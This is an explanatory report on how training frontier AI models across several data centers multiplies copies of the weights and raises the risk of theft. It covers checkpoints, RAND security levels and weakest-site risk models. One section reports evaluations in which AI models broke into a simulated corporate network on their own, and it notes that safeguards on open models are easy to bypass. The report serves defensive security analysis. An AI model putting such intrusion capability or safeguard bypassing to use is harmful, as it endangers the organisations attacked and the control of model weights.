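# How training across several sites enlarges the attack surface for frontier model weights

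## Why frontier training is spread over several sites, and what there is to steal

Multi-site training means training one AI model, under one developer, in two or more distant data centers at the same time. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, use it because their largest training runs are outgrowing the electricity and land available at a single campus. Dedicated fiber connects the campuses so that chips in different states can work on the same model. This affects security because a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A run over several sites normally keeps that file in several places.

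In this report, a site is one data center campus with its own perimeter, staff and network boundary. Companies usually speak of "datacenters" instead, which can mislead because two data centers may stand behind the same fence. An inter-site link is the fiber connection that carries training traffic between sites.

### What a training run produces

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text, and calculate how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. These results, one number per weight, make up the gradient. An update rule, called the optimizer, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. A training run repeats this step a great many times.

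Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Many training recipes also keep a high-precision copy of each weight. These extra numbers are called the optimizer state. Engineers periodically save it to disk with the weights because hardware fails often at this scale. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes interruptions several times an hour. A run that crashes can restart from the latest saved copy, called a checkpoint.

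DeepMind's Gopher, an older model, had 280 billion weights. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) puts the weights and the Adam optimizer state together at 2.5 tebibytes. Each weight took 2 bytes, and the two running averages Adam keeps for it took 4 bytes each, which makes 10 bytes per weight, or 2.8 trillion bytes in all. The weights alone were a fifth of that, about 560 gigabytes. A thief who takes only the weights can run the model or train it further for a new purpose. The optimizer state mostly helps someone who wants to continue the original run. At 2 bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive.

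### One step over two sites

The usual way to share a run between sites is data parallelism: copy the model, split the data. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the open internet, contains a compact account of the standard procedure. For two sites it goes like this:

1. Both sites begin the step with a full copy of the model and identical weights.
2. The developer splits the batch in two, and each site computes a gradient, *g*₁ or *g*₂, from its own half.
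3. The sites send each other their gradients and take the average.
4. Each site applies the same update, roughly *w* ← *w* − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2, where *w* stands for the weights and η for the size of the step.

This is only roughly true, because Adam uses the average to update its running averages, then uses those to update the weights. The exchange is called synchronization, and it keeps the two copies from diverging. The batch need not be split equally. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of one campus with 100,000 chips and another with 75,000. The smaller campus gets a batch about three-quarters the size of the larger one's, and its result is weighted accordingly in the average.

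No chip can start the next training step until the last gradient has arrived. In Microsoft's November 2025 article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Azure chief technology officer Mark Russinovich explains that one slow part leaves all the other chips idle. Distance adds delay because light travels through fiber at about 208,000 kilometers a second. Patel and colleagues calculate a round trip of 43 milliseconds between the American coasts, excluding equipment delays. The same calculation gives about 11 milliseconds for sites 700 miles apart.

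Within a site, engineers also split the model itself across many chips, because a frontier model is far too big for one. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google divided Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, within each "superpod", a tightly wired block of chips. It used data parallelism between superpods, some of which were in different data centers. Each superpod therefore held the whole model, spread across its chips.

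Low-communication training lets groups of chips synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group takes H steps on its own before the groups compare how far their weights have moved. This cuts total traffic by a factor of H (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Every group still keeps its own complete copy of the model, so the number of copies stays the same.

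### Why one campus may not be enough

Keeping every chip in one place would be simpler, and developers did so for as long as they could. The main obstacle is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Using several smaller sites also saves time, because permits, grid connections and construction can proceed in parallel.

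Microsoft likewise cites the availability of land and power as its reason for building a second training site so far from the first, and Russinovich adds that a modern run needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a technical post from the same month, Scott Guthrie, who heads the cloud business, writes that large training jobs are outpacing the power and space of any single facility. As a smaller benefit, he mentions that a fast network lets supercomputers of different generations work together, so older chips stay useful.

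Microsoft has a commercial interest in this network because it sells capacity on it, but outside estimates are consistent with its account. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images, filings and company statements, puts the power for computing equipment at the Wisconsin site at 369 megawatts in July 2026 and projects 2,263 megawatts for the second quarter of 2028. The projected figure is about six times the 2026 one but still less than half of 5 gigawatts.

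A serious counterexample is the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Once complete, it would have twice the capacity needed for a 5-gigawatt run, so a developer with enough money and patience could presumably keep even a run of that size on one site. Whether it would want to is less clear, because adding the chips at its other campuses would still make the run bigger.

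### What companies have disclosed and what analysts infer

Google has the longest public record of training across several sites. It reports that it trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers in 2023, and that it later trained the Gemini 2.5 models the same way, using synchronous data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters." The chips spent 93.4 percent of that run computing, so the method works at full scale with little waiting.

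Google does not say how far apart those data centers are. The distance matters for security because separate campuses do not share a perimeter and guard force the way halls on one campus do. Patel and colleagues infer that Google trains over several campuses within a region. They describe three Google campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles from one another, with a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska, and a similar group around Columbus, Ohio. Their article, from September 2024, also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as already moving from one campus to several. They inferred this from construction and company plans, and neither developer had announced it.

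Little is publicly known about where GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, was trained. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions training on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". The plural suggests more than one machine but doesn't show where they were. Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained in more than one data center, and add that the distances between the sites are not public for either model.

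Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, are the clearest case of long-distance training, at least as a plan. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and a month later Microsoft presented the two as parts of one "AI superfactory", a network of sites that work on a single training job. They are connected by a dedicated fiber network that totals 120,000 miles across the country. Microsoft laid some of the fiber new and repurposed some it had bought years before. It names OpenAI and its own Superintelligence Team among the users.

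The announcement came before the Wisconsin facility was running. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had first brought equipment online there in April 2026 and that the facility was now fully operational. A training run across the two new sites is therefore very unlikely to have started before spring 2026. In these announcements, Microsoft does not name any model trained across both sites. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a "likely" user of the Wisconsin site, which is again an inference.

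*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports research in which Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing lines between data centers can carry that much, so the method needs no new fiber. But 12 billion weights is small by frontier standards, and Douillard presents the work as one of several approaches that Google is exploring. The newsletter Data Center Richness expects such methods to supplement the biggest clusters, not replace them. So far, Google's statements establish that frontier models are trained across several data centers, but the evidence for frontier training across sites hundreds of miles apart is Microsoft's stated purpose and what it has built.

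### One developer or many parties

People often confuse multi-site training with another practice that uses some of the same algorithms, and Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for the two. "Distributed" training uses several distant pools of computing power under one coordinating organization. "Decentralized" training uses computers contributed by a community of volunteers or investors, without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues also sort known models by number of locations and number of parties. xAI's Grok 3 was trained by one party at one location, GPT-4.5 by one party at many locations, and INTELLECT-1 by many parties at many locations, with contributors on several continents using ordinary internet connections.

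In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion weights across three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometers apart. The run counts as distributed because one team was in charge, but it is a borderline case because others owned the machines. The result was clearly worse than training in one place, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 34.7 against 28.2. The team calls the method "operational rather than competitive."

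The distinction determines whether there is anything to steal. Kryś and colleagues describe decentralized projects as mostly aiming for open models that the contributors own together, and a thief gains nothing by stealing weights that will be published. Those projects raise other concerns, such as whether a government could detect or stop a training run. A single developer that trains at its own secured sites and sells access to the model has to keep the weights secret, and each new site is another place where it must protect them.

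### What a thief gains, and who might try

The main public study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It singles out the weights because all the expensive inputs to a model (data, computing time and improvements in method) go into producing them. It cites training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief has to pay. Running GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Apart from computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

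Commercial loss is only part of the harm from stolen weights. A developer that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't get the copy back. RAND's researchers count at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. They point to Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

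Stolen weights are also of limited use, because newer models will overtake them. Serving a large model to many users takes specialized chips, which Kryś and colleagues note are beyond the means of most actors. A state or a large company would therefore probably gain the most from a theft, though a small group with one dangerous purpose might not need to serve many users.

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each including the abilities of those below it. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

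| Attacker category | Who, and what kind of operation | Security level | What protection at that level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers who try everyone and target no one | SL1 | Probably stops amateurs |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups making a moderate effort | SL2 | Probably stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Probably stops crime syndicates and insiders |
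| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in routine operations of which they can run over 100 a year | SL4 | Probably stops most of these operations |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them | SL5 | Could plausibly stop most of these operations |

The wording is deliberately weaker toward the bottom of the table. In 2024 RAND's researchers judged SL5 out of reach for anyone, and their experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would already hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, which matters especially for new sites, because a site at SL2 offers no assurance against its own staff.

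### Copies, people and links

The first reason to think multi-site training makes theft easier is that it creates more copies of the weights. Each copy is worth the same to a thief, so excellent security elsewhere does not make up for one poorly protected copy. RAND's list of 38 routes to the weights includes an extra copy with weaker protection than the rest. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, says that research ideas are very hard to contain because they spread through documents, code and conversation, whereas weights "can be centralized and secured." Multi-site training gives up part of that advantage. Developers who serve a model to the public already have copies of it in many data centers, but a model still in training is usually ahead of anything on sale, and its developer does not yet need copies to serve customers.

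More sites also mean more people. Microsoft counts nearly 550 full-time employees at its first Wisconsin facility. Most presumably never come near a system that holds weights, so the headcount overstates the exposure. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how far a developer must restrict access. Some insisted that the number of people with authorized access has to fall to the low tens, and others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

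The links between sites also make it harder to use the size of frontier weights as a defense. RAND treats that size as a help to the defender, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. An outgoing-data cap, which limits how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights, builds on this advantage. At 20 gigabytes a day, a 2-terabyte model would take 100 days to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps even without considering a second site, with some calling them an extremely useful tool and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Ordinary data-parallel training across two sites makes the conflict with legitimate work much worse. At every step, each site has to send out a gradient with one number for every weight, which is about as much data as the model itself, so a cap tight enough to hold back a thief would also halt training.

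## How the risk of theft grows with the number of sites

If every site holds a usable copy of the weights, a theft from any one of them is enough to lose the model. This is the weakest-site claim, and the weakest site is the one from which an attacker can most easily take a usable copy. To steal the weights, an intruder must both reach them and get them out, so the relevant risk at site i is pᵢ, the chance that a thief gets a complete copy out of it in a given year.

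A training run spread over several sites can't be safer from theft than its weakest site, and it can be much less safe, because the stronger sites may be breached too. How much less safe depends on what attackers do and on whether the sites' defenses tend to fail together.

### Three ways to add up the risk

Suppose first that attackers try every site, and that the outcome at one has no bearing on the outcome at another. The weights stay secret only if every site holds, so the chance of losing them is

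P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

While the individual risks are small, P is close to their sum, and doubling the number of equally secure sites nearly doubles the risk.

An attacker who has the resources for only one attempt and knows which site is weakest will target that site. The risk of theft is then max pᵢ, the largest of the individual sites' risks, so adding a site raises it only if the new site is weaker than all the existing ones.

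The same formula applies if attackers try every site but the failures are fully correlated. This would happen, for example, if the sites ran similar equipment and the severity of the software flaws discovered in a given year determined which sites were breached. Any flaw severe enough to breach a strong site would also breach the weakest one, so the strong sites add nothing to the total risk, which is again max pᵢ.

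The numbers in this table are invented. A "strong" site has a 2 percent risk of theft per year and a "weak" one 10 percent.

| Sites holding a full copy | Independent attempts at every site | One attempt at the weakest site, or fully correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| One strong site | 2% | 2% |
| Five strong sites | 9.6% | 2% |
| Four strong sites and one weak | 17.0% | 10% |
| The same, with the weak site's risk halved | 12.4% | 5% |
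| The same, with one strong site's risk removed altogether | 15.3% | 10% |

If attempts on different sites succeed or fail independently, going from one strong site to four strong sites and one weak one raises the risk of theft from 2 percent to 17 percent. About half of the increase comes from having five sites at all, and the other half from one of them being weak. Halving the weak site's risk lowers the total by 4.6 percentage points, whereas making a strong site perfect, which would surely cost far more, lowers it by only 1.7. If the attacker makes a single attempt, aimed at the weakest site, perfecting a strong site doesn't reduce the risk at all. The three models give different totals, but in all of them the next dollar is best spent on the weak site.

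If attackers try every site, the total risk across these five is between 10 percent (the largest single risk) and 18 percent (the sum of all five), however the failures are related. It can be lower only if attackers skip some sites. An attacker who picks one site at random succeeds 3.6 percent of the time, so hiding which site is weak offers some protection.

Nobody has published real values for pᵢ. The closest substitute is RAND's set of scores for how feasible each route to the weights is for each category of attacker. The scores are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They are useful for ranking dangers, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a site's annual risk is 2 percent or 10 percent.

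### What the formulas leave out

Real sites under one developer share software, administrators and login systems, which can lower or raise the total risk of theft. Suppose that one percentage point of each site's risk in the example comes from a flaw in common software that would open all five sites at once. Each site's risk is unchanged, but the total falls from 17 percent to 13.6 because some of the failures now coincide. This is hardly a reason to share systems, because sharing may also add risk. If a shared system adds a 1 percent chance of losing everything on top of the original risks, the total rises to nearly 18 percent. Shared credentials are a particular problem because an account that administrators use at every site is exposed wherever any of them logs in.

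Trusted connections between sites can also raise the risk of theft, even when the number of copies stays the same. If every site already holds a full copy, an intruder at the weak site has no need to go further. But some sites hold no weights and can still reach the systems that do. For example, a single strong site might have a 2 percent risk of theft and be connected to an office or a small data center that intruders have a 10 percent chance of entering. If one in three of those intruders can move on and take the weights, the risk rises to about 5 percent.

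The formulas also change if each site holds only a part of the model that is useless without the rest. A thief would then need to succeed at every site. If security failures at the sites are independent, the total risk is the product of the individual risks, which is tiny. Ordinary data-parallel training rules this out, because every site needs the whole model.

### Why a weak site may stay weak

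A site can stay weak for a long time if whoever pays for its security has little to lose. Economists study this as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group no matter who pays for them. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats the reliability of a shared system as a good of this kind. People who bear the cost of their own effort but share the benefit tend to do too little. How much too little depends on how the separate efforts combine, and here Varian uses a distinction that Hirshleifer drew in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Write xᵢ for what each party contributes and X for what the group ends up with:

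- Total effort: X is the sum of the xᵢ, as when neighbors pile sandbags on one heap.
- Weakest link: X = min xᵢ, as when each neighbor maintains a stretch of the same sea wall.
- Best shot: X = max xᵢ, as when any one success is enough for everybody.

Under the weakest-link rule, the total equals the smallest contribution, so each contributor has what Hirshleifer calls a "veto on the total". If pᵢ is the chance that site i's copy is stolen within a year, the site's contribution xᵢ is 1 − pᵢ, the chance that it keeps the copy. The rule then gives 1 − max pᵢ, which is exactly the chance of keeping the weights when the attacker targets the weakest site.

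In theory, free riding is less severe when security depends on the weakest site than when it depends on everyone's combined effort. An operator that cuts corners can rely on the others' work if efforts add up, but under the weakest-link rule its neglect exposes every operator, including itself. A post on social distancing, collected by Altmetric, quotes Hirshleifer's result that underprovision tends to be "considerably moderated" under this rule. The weakest-link structure alone therefore doesn't show that separate operators will neglect security.

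A group of operators that starts with weak security can stay that way, because no operator gains by exceeding the lowest level of security among the others. The operators of a training run may also have very unequal stakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $500 million and the company that runs the weak site $10 million, mostly in lost business. Halving that site's risk would cost $1 million a year and reduce the chance of theft by 4.6 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $23 million a year to the developer but less than $500,000 to the site's operator, so the operator will decline to pay for it if left to itself.

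The developer can pay for the improvement or require it in the contract, provided it can check that the work was done. If the developer owns all five sites, most of the gap disappears, although site managers with separate budgets and construction deadlines could recreate it on a smaller scale. Even then, the developer will weigh its own losses more heavily than the public's. RAND makes the related point that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can have consequences far beyond its own organization.

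### The case for several sites

A single campus is more dangerous than several sites for some threats, because it gives attackers one obvious target and puts everything the developer has in one place. If fire or sabotage destroys one of several sites, the run survives as long as another copy does, so protection against destruction follows the best-shot rule and improves with every copy. Secrecy follows the weakest-link rule, or something worse, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and gains as much by taking it from any of five smaller sites as from a single campus.

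A stronger version of the objection is that a campus with five times as many chips may not have the same 2 percent risk as a small one, because it would need more technicians, contractors and equipment, each of which adds some chance of failure. If risk rises in proportion to these additions, the large campus has a risk near 10 percent, and splitting it into five sites changes almost nothing. If risk comes mainly from things that each site needs one of, such as a perimeter, a guard force, a network boundary and a local management team, then five sites are about five times as risky as one. The truth is probably in between, and the table is closer to the second view because it gives one site a risk of 2 percent without stating its size.

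A developer deciding whether to add sites has to compare the resulting risk with what the same care and money would achieve at one site. If a single site would have a 2 percent risk of theft, each of five sites would have to get down to about 0.4 percent to match it. Some of the cost of doing that is shared, since engineers can design a secure system once and install it five times, but guards, background checks and inspections cost money at every site. A rich and careful company can still reasonably say that its five sites are safer than a poorer rival's one, because five sites at 2 percent each have a combined risk of 9.6 percent, slightly below that of a single site at 10 percent.

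Using more sites might also shorten the time the weights are exposed. In the independent model, five sites for one year carry the same risk as one equally secure site for five years, so a run that finishes five times faster on five sites would add no risk. In practice, though, developers add sites largely to make runs bigger, and the extra copies keep adding risk until the developer deletes them.

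Controlled tests would show how risk grows with the number of sites sooner than a record of thefts would. If a developer ran five sites for two years without losing the weights, the annual risk at each site could still be high, since even a risk of 26 percent would produce such a record one time in twenty. To test the sites directly, the developer could send the same red team, people it pays to attack its own systems, to each one with the same time and budget. The results would show how far the sites differ and whether an approach that works at one also works at the next, which is the correlation that accounts for the difference between 10 and 17 percent in the example. Comparing a large campus with several small ones that have the same total number of chips would test the objection about size. The objection is largely right if serious findings rise with staff and equipment, and the weakest-site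 argument is largely right if they rise with the number of sites. Companies have good reason to keep such results confidential, so outsiders may not see them.

### Cheaper attacks and the search for a weak site

Which model fits best depends partly on what an attempt costs. An attacker has reason to try a site when the chance of success times the value of the weights exceeds the cost, including the cost of being caught. If the weights are worth 100 million dollars to an attacker, an attempt is worth 10 million at the weak site and 2 million at a strong one. At 5 million dollars per attempt, only the weak site is worth attacking, and the risk is 10 percent. If the cost falls to 1 million, an attacker who fails at the weak site has reason to try the others, and the risk rises to about 17 percent, although no site's defenses have changed. Cheap reconnaissance also raises the risk, because it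 lets an attacker look for the weak site instead of picking one at random.

AI is lowering the price of breaking into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders used stronger security controls than in an earlier range, The Last Ones, and planted no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours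 and cost 168 dollars, compared with 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, trying five such networks would cost 840 dollars in model use, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model is worth.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details the test's serious limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models had no login credentials. The next version will test starts from outside and from a foothold separately. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The test also did not measure whether a model could carry terabytes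 of weights out unnoticed.

For a developer with several sites, the most important limitation is that Zero Energy's network had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, so a model lost nothing by making attempts that were easy to detect. At a real developer, a clumsy attempt at one site could alert the staff at all the others, and the attempts would no longer be independent. Sharing alarms quickly between sites could make attacking all five much less attractive than the price suggests, but a developer whose sites report to different companies might not notice that the attempts were connected.

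Other limits mean the result may understate what the models can do. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", and in its earlier range tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI gave it more computing power per attempt. There is some contrary evidence about the hardest targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 percent of easy challenges and 39 percent of hard ones, but none in the "Elite" class. If that pattern holds for data centers, automation widens the gap in risk between a weak site and an excellent one, at least for a while, and makes a single neglected site more dangerous.

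Safeguards on commercial models may delay attackers less than defenders would hope. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that freely downloadable models trail the frontier in cyber performance by four to seven months and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. In any case, an intelligence agency need not rely on a model whose safeguards block its requests.

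Reports of real attacks are consistent with attackers making more attempts by familiar means. In early November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of the weaknesses behind these attacks were new and that the agency was concerned about organizations that fail at the basics. The attacks targeted organizations of all kinds, few of which would be as hard to enter as a frontier developer. Still, a developer is most likely to get the basics wrong at a new site in its first months, when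 it has temporary staff and half-finished systems.

Developers can use the same models to search their own sites for flaws before anyone else does. When AISI tried this on its own source code, it got many reports of serious problems, but an experienced engineer found that a lot of them were minor, impossible to exploit in practice or already dealt with elsewhere. The method was easy to set up, but sorting the reports took so much of the best engineers' time that it became the most labor-intensive method AISI tried. Such engineers' time may be the scarcest resource for a developer with five sites, because wherever local systems differ, someone who knows them has to read the reports.

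## Which sites hold copies of the weights

The weakest-site claim holds only if each site has a complete, usable copy of the weights. To check this, we can follow one model through a training run and see where its weights end up. Our example model has a trillion weights, so a copy at 2 bytes per weight takes up 2 terabytes. During the run, there are such copies in the chips, in the memory of ordinary servers, on disk, in archives and, in the later stages, in clusters that another company may operate.

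### Live copies

Every site in an ordinary data-parallel run needs the whole model, so its chips hold a complete, current copy until the run ends. For a model with a trillion weights, they hold much more than the 2 terabytes that the 2-byte weights take up. A 2-byte number is too coarse to register a very small change, so training software commonly keeps a 4-byte "main" copy of each weight, updates that, and rounds it to get the 2-byte weight for the next step. Adam also keeps two 4-byte running averages for each weight, which brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes, before counting gradients. Engineers often divide the main copy and the averages among chips that would otherwise store duplicates. If they did this across sites, each site would hold only part of this optimizer state, but it would still need all of the 2-byte weights, which are enough to run the model.

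In some designs, a site holds only part of the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training runs on clusters that each have the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and too little memory for a very large model. Some of these runs divide the model among groups of clusters, which is less efficient because the clusters then have to exchange compressed intermediate results. A campus with tens of thousands of chips has enough memory for the whole model, so its developer would split it only by choice.

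Low-communication training can produce more live copies of the weights than there are sites. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into "learners", each of which trains its own full copy of the model, while a central program called the syncer merges their results. After every step, each learner also copies its model into the main memory of the servers next to its chips, so that the syncer can fetch pieces without interrupting training. The syncer keeps the merged weights on machines without AI chips. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a test of a 12-billion-weight model across the United States used eight learners: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. That run therefore had at least 17 copies, with eight in chips, eight in server memory and one in the syncer. The learners' copies differ slightly between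 merges, but each is a working model.

Adding learners can make better use of available chips. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single data-parallel job got useful work out of the cluster 40 percent of the time. With 16 learners the figure was 86 percent, because a failure stopped only one of them. Learners can share a site, so adding them creates more copies of the weights but doesn't necessarily require more sites. Google also tested "scavenging", which means adding learners for part of a run wherever chips are free. Going from 4 learners to 16 during simulated periods of spare capacity shortened the training of a small model by 38 percent. Every temporary learner needs the whole model, so a site that lends its idle chips for one night receives a complete copy.

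### Checkpoints and recovery copies

A checkpoint is larger than the model it saves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on the training software for the Olmo models, lists the contents of one: the 4-byte main weights and Adam's two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per weight, and less than 50 megabytes for everything else, including step counters, the position in the training data and the run's configuration. The software leaves out the 2-byte weights because it can recreate them by rounding. A model with 166.7 billion weights produced a checkpoint of 2 terabytes, so one with a trillion weights would produce about 12. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 13.8 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, about what one would expect if its checkpoint also included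 the 2-byte weights.

A checkpoint is at least as useful to a thief as a live copy. A third of it is the weights at high precision, which convert to the usual 2 terabytes. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. That would shrink the trillion-weight model to 500 gigabytes. The checkpoint also labels each block of numbers with its name and shape and comes with the configuration, so the thief has little need to work out the architecture. The Olmo format doesn't depend on how the original run arranged its chips. It is meant to load on a different arrangement, though its designers have not published a test of this.

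The other two-thirds of the file is optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (2024), a study of checkpointing methods, explains that engineers can't leave it out to save space, because a successful restart depends on it.

A training run needs each checkpoint only until it has saved the next one. Software can delete older checkpoints automatically, but researchers may want to keep some so they can restart training from an earlier point. The Olmo team, for example, went back to step 6,000 of a run and started three continuations from that checkpoint to compare number formats. Storing checkpoints requires no AI chips, so archived copies can be kept in any large storage system, possibly for years after the run.

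The number of sites that store checkpoints is a design choice. In a synchronous run, every site has the same weights, so one site can write the checkpoint for all. The Olmo software writes each duplicated piece only once. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner saves its own weights and optimizer state to its own directory, and the syncer saves the merged weights. One checkpoint of a run with eight learners therefore contains nine versions of the model. If each directory is at its learner's site, every site accumulates stored copies.

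Decoupled DiLoCo also makes copies to recover from failures. A learner that returns after a long interruption, or joins in the middle of a run, copies a healthy learner's weights and optimizer state, which together are about three times the size of the weights alone. The healthy learner may be in another part of the country, and the transfer is automatic, so the system sends complete copies between sites during normal operation.

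### Copies that generate training samples

After the main stage of training, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Each cluster that generates these attempts, or samples, has to run the model, so it holds a full set of weights, which the developer keeps replacing with newer ones. These clusters do not need optimizer state, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes them as working with the 2-byte weights alone. A site that only generates samples therefore holds the compact version of the model, which is the most convenient to steal.

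Sample generation can easily be done far from the training cluster. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor trained a coding model with sample-generating clusters in the United States and Europe, in partnership with Fireworks AI. After every training step, Cursor's system uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage. Each sample-generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the current weights, without a direct connection to the training cluster. Cursor also sent weights across regions to the machines that tested the model during training.

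An attacker could also steal the model from the shared storage in such an arrangement. Applying the whole chain of changes to the starting weights gives the complete model, though one set of changes is useless alone. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), which tests ways of sending new weights to sample generators, likewise passes them through storage whenever training and generation happen in different clusters. The developer can avoid this where the two share a fast network. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends new weights directly from the training chips to the sample-generating chips, without passing through server memory or cloud storage. The transfer leaves no copy on disk, though the number of running copies stays the same.

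Many copies of a model can run at once. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a tool from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that updates Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, on thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. If each copy occupied 32 chips, 3,200 chips would hold a hundred copies.

### Counting the copies

The number of copies depends on what counts as a separate copy. The table below counts all the training chips at a site as one copy, because the same defenses protect them, and all the sample-generating chips at a site as another. It assumes that each site keeps a copy in server memory and its two latest checkpoints, that one site archives ten older checkpoints, and that a run over several sites passes on new weights through shared storage. A copy of any kind in the table is enough to run the model.

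| Kind of copy | Contents and size | How long it lasts | One site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Weights and optimizer state, 14 TB | The whole run, changing at every step | 1 | 4 |
| Server memory | Weights, 2 TB | The whole run, changing at every step | 1 | 4 |
| Recent checkpoints | Weights and optimizer state, 12 TB each | Hours or days | 2 | 8 |
| Archived checkpoints | Weights and optimizer state, 12 TB each | Months or years | 10 | 10 |
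| Sample generation | Weights, 2 TB | The reinforcement-learning stage | 1 | 4 |
| Shared storage for new weights | Weights and later changes, 2 TB or more | Until someone deletes them | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 15 | 31 |

Going from one site to four only roughly doubles the number of copies, because the archive doesn't have to grow. If only one site saved checkpoints and generated samples, and the developer did without the copies in server memory and shared storage, four sites would need 17 copies and one site would need 14. The three extra copies are the live ones at the three new sites, which ordinary data-parallel training requires. Removing the other copies therefore doesn't reduce the number of sites from which a thief can take the model.

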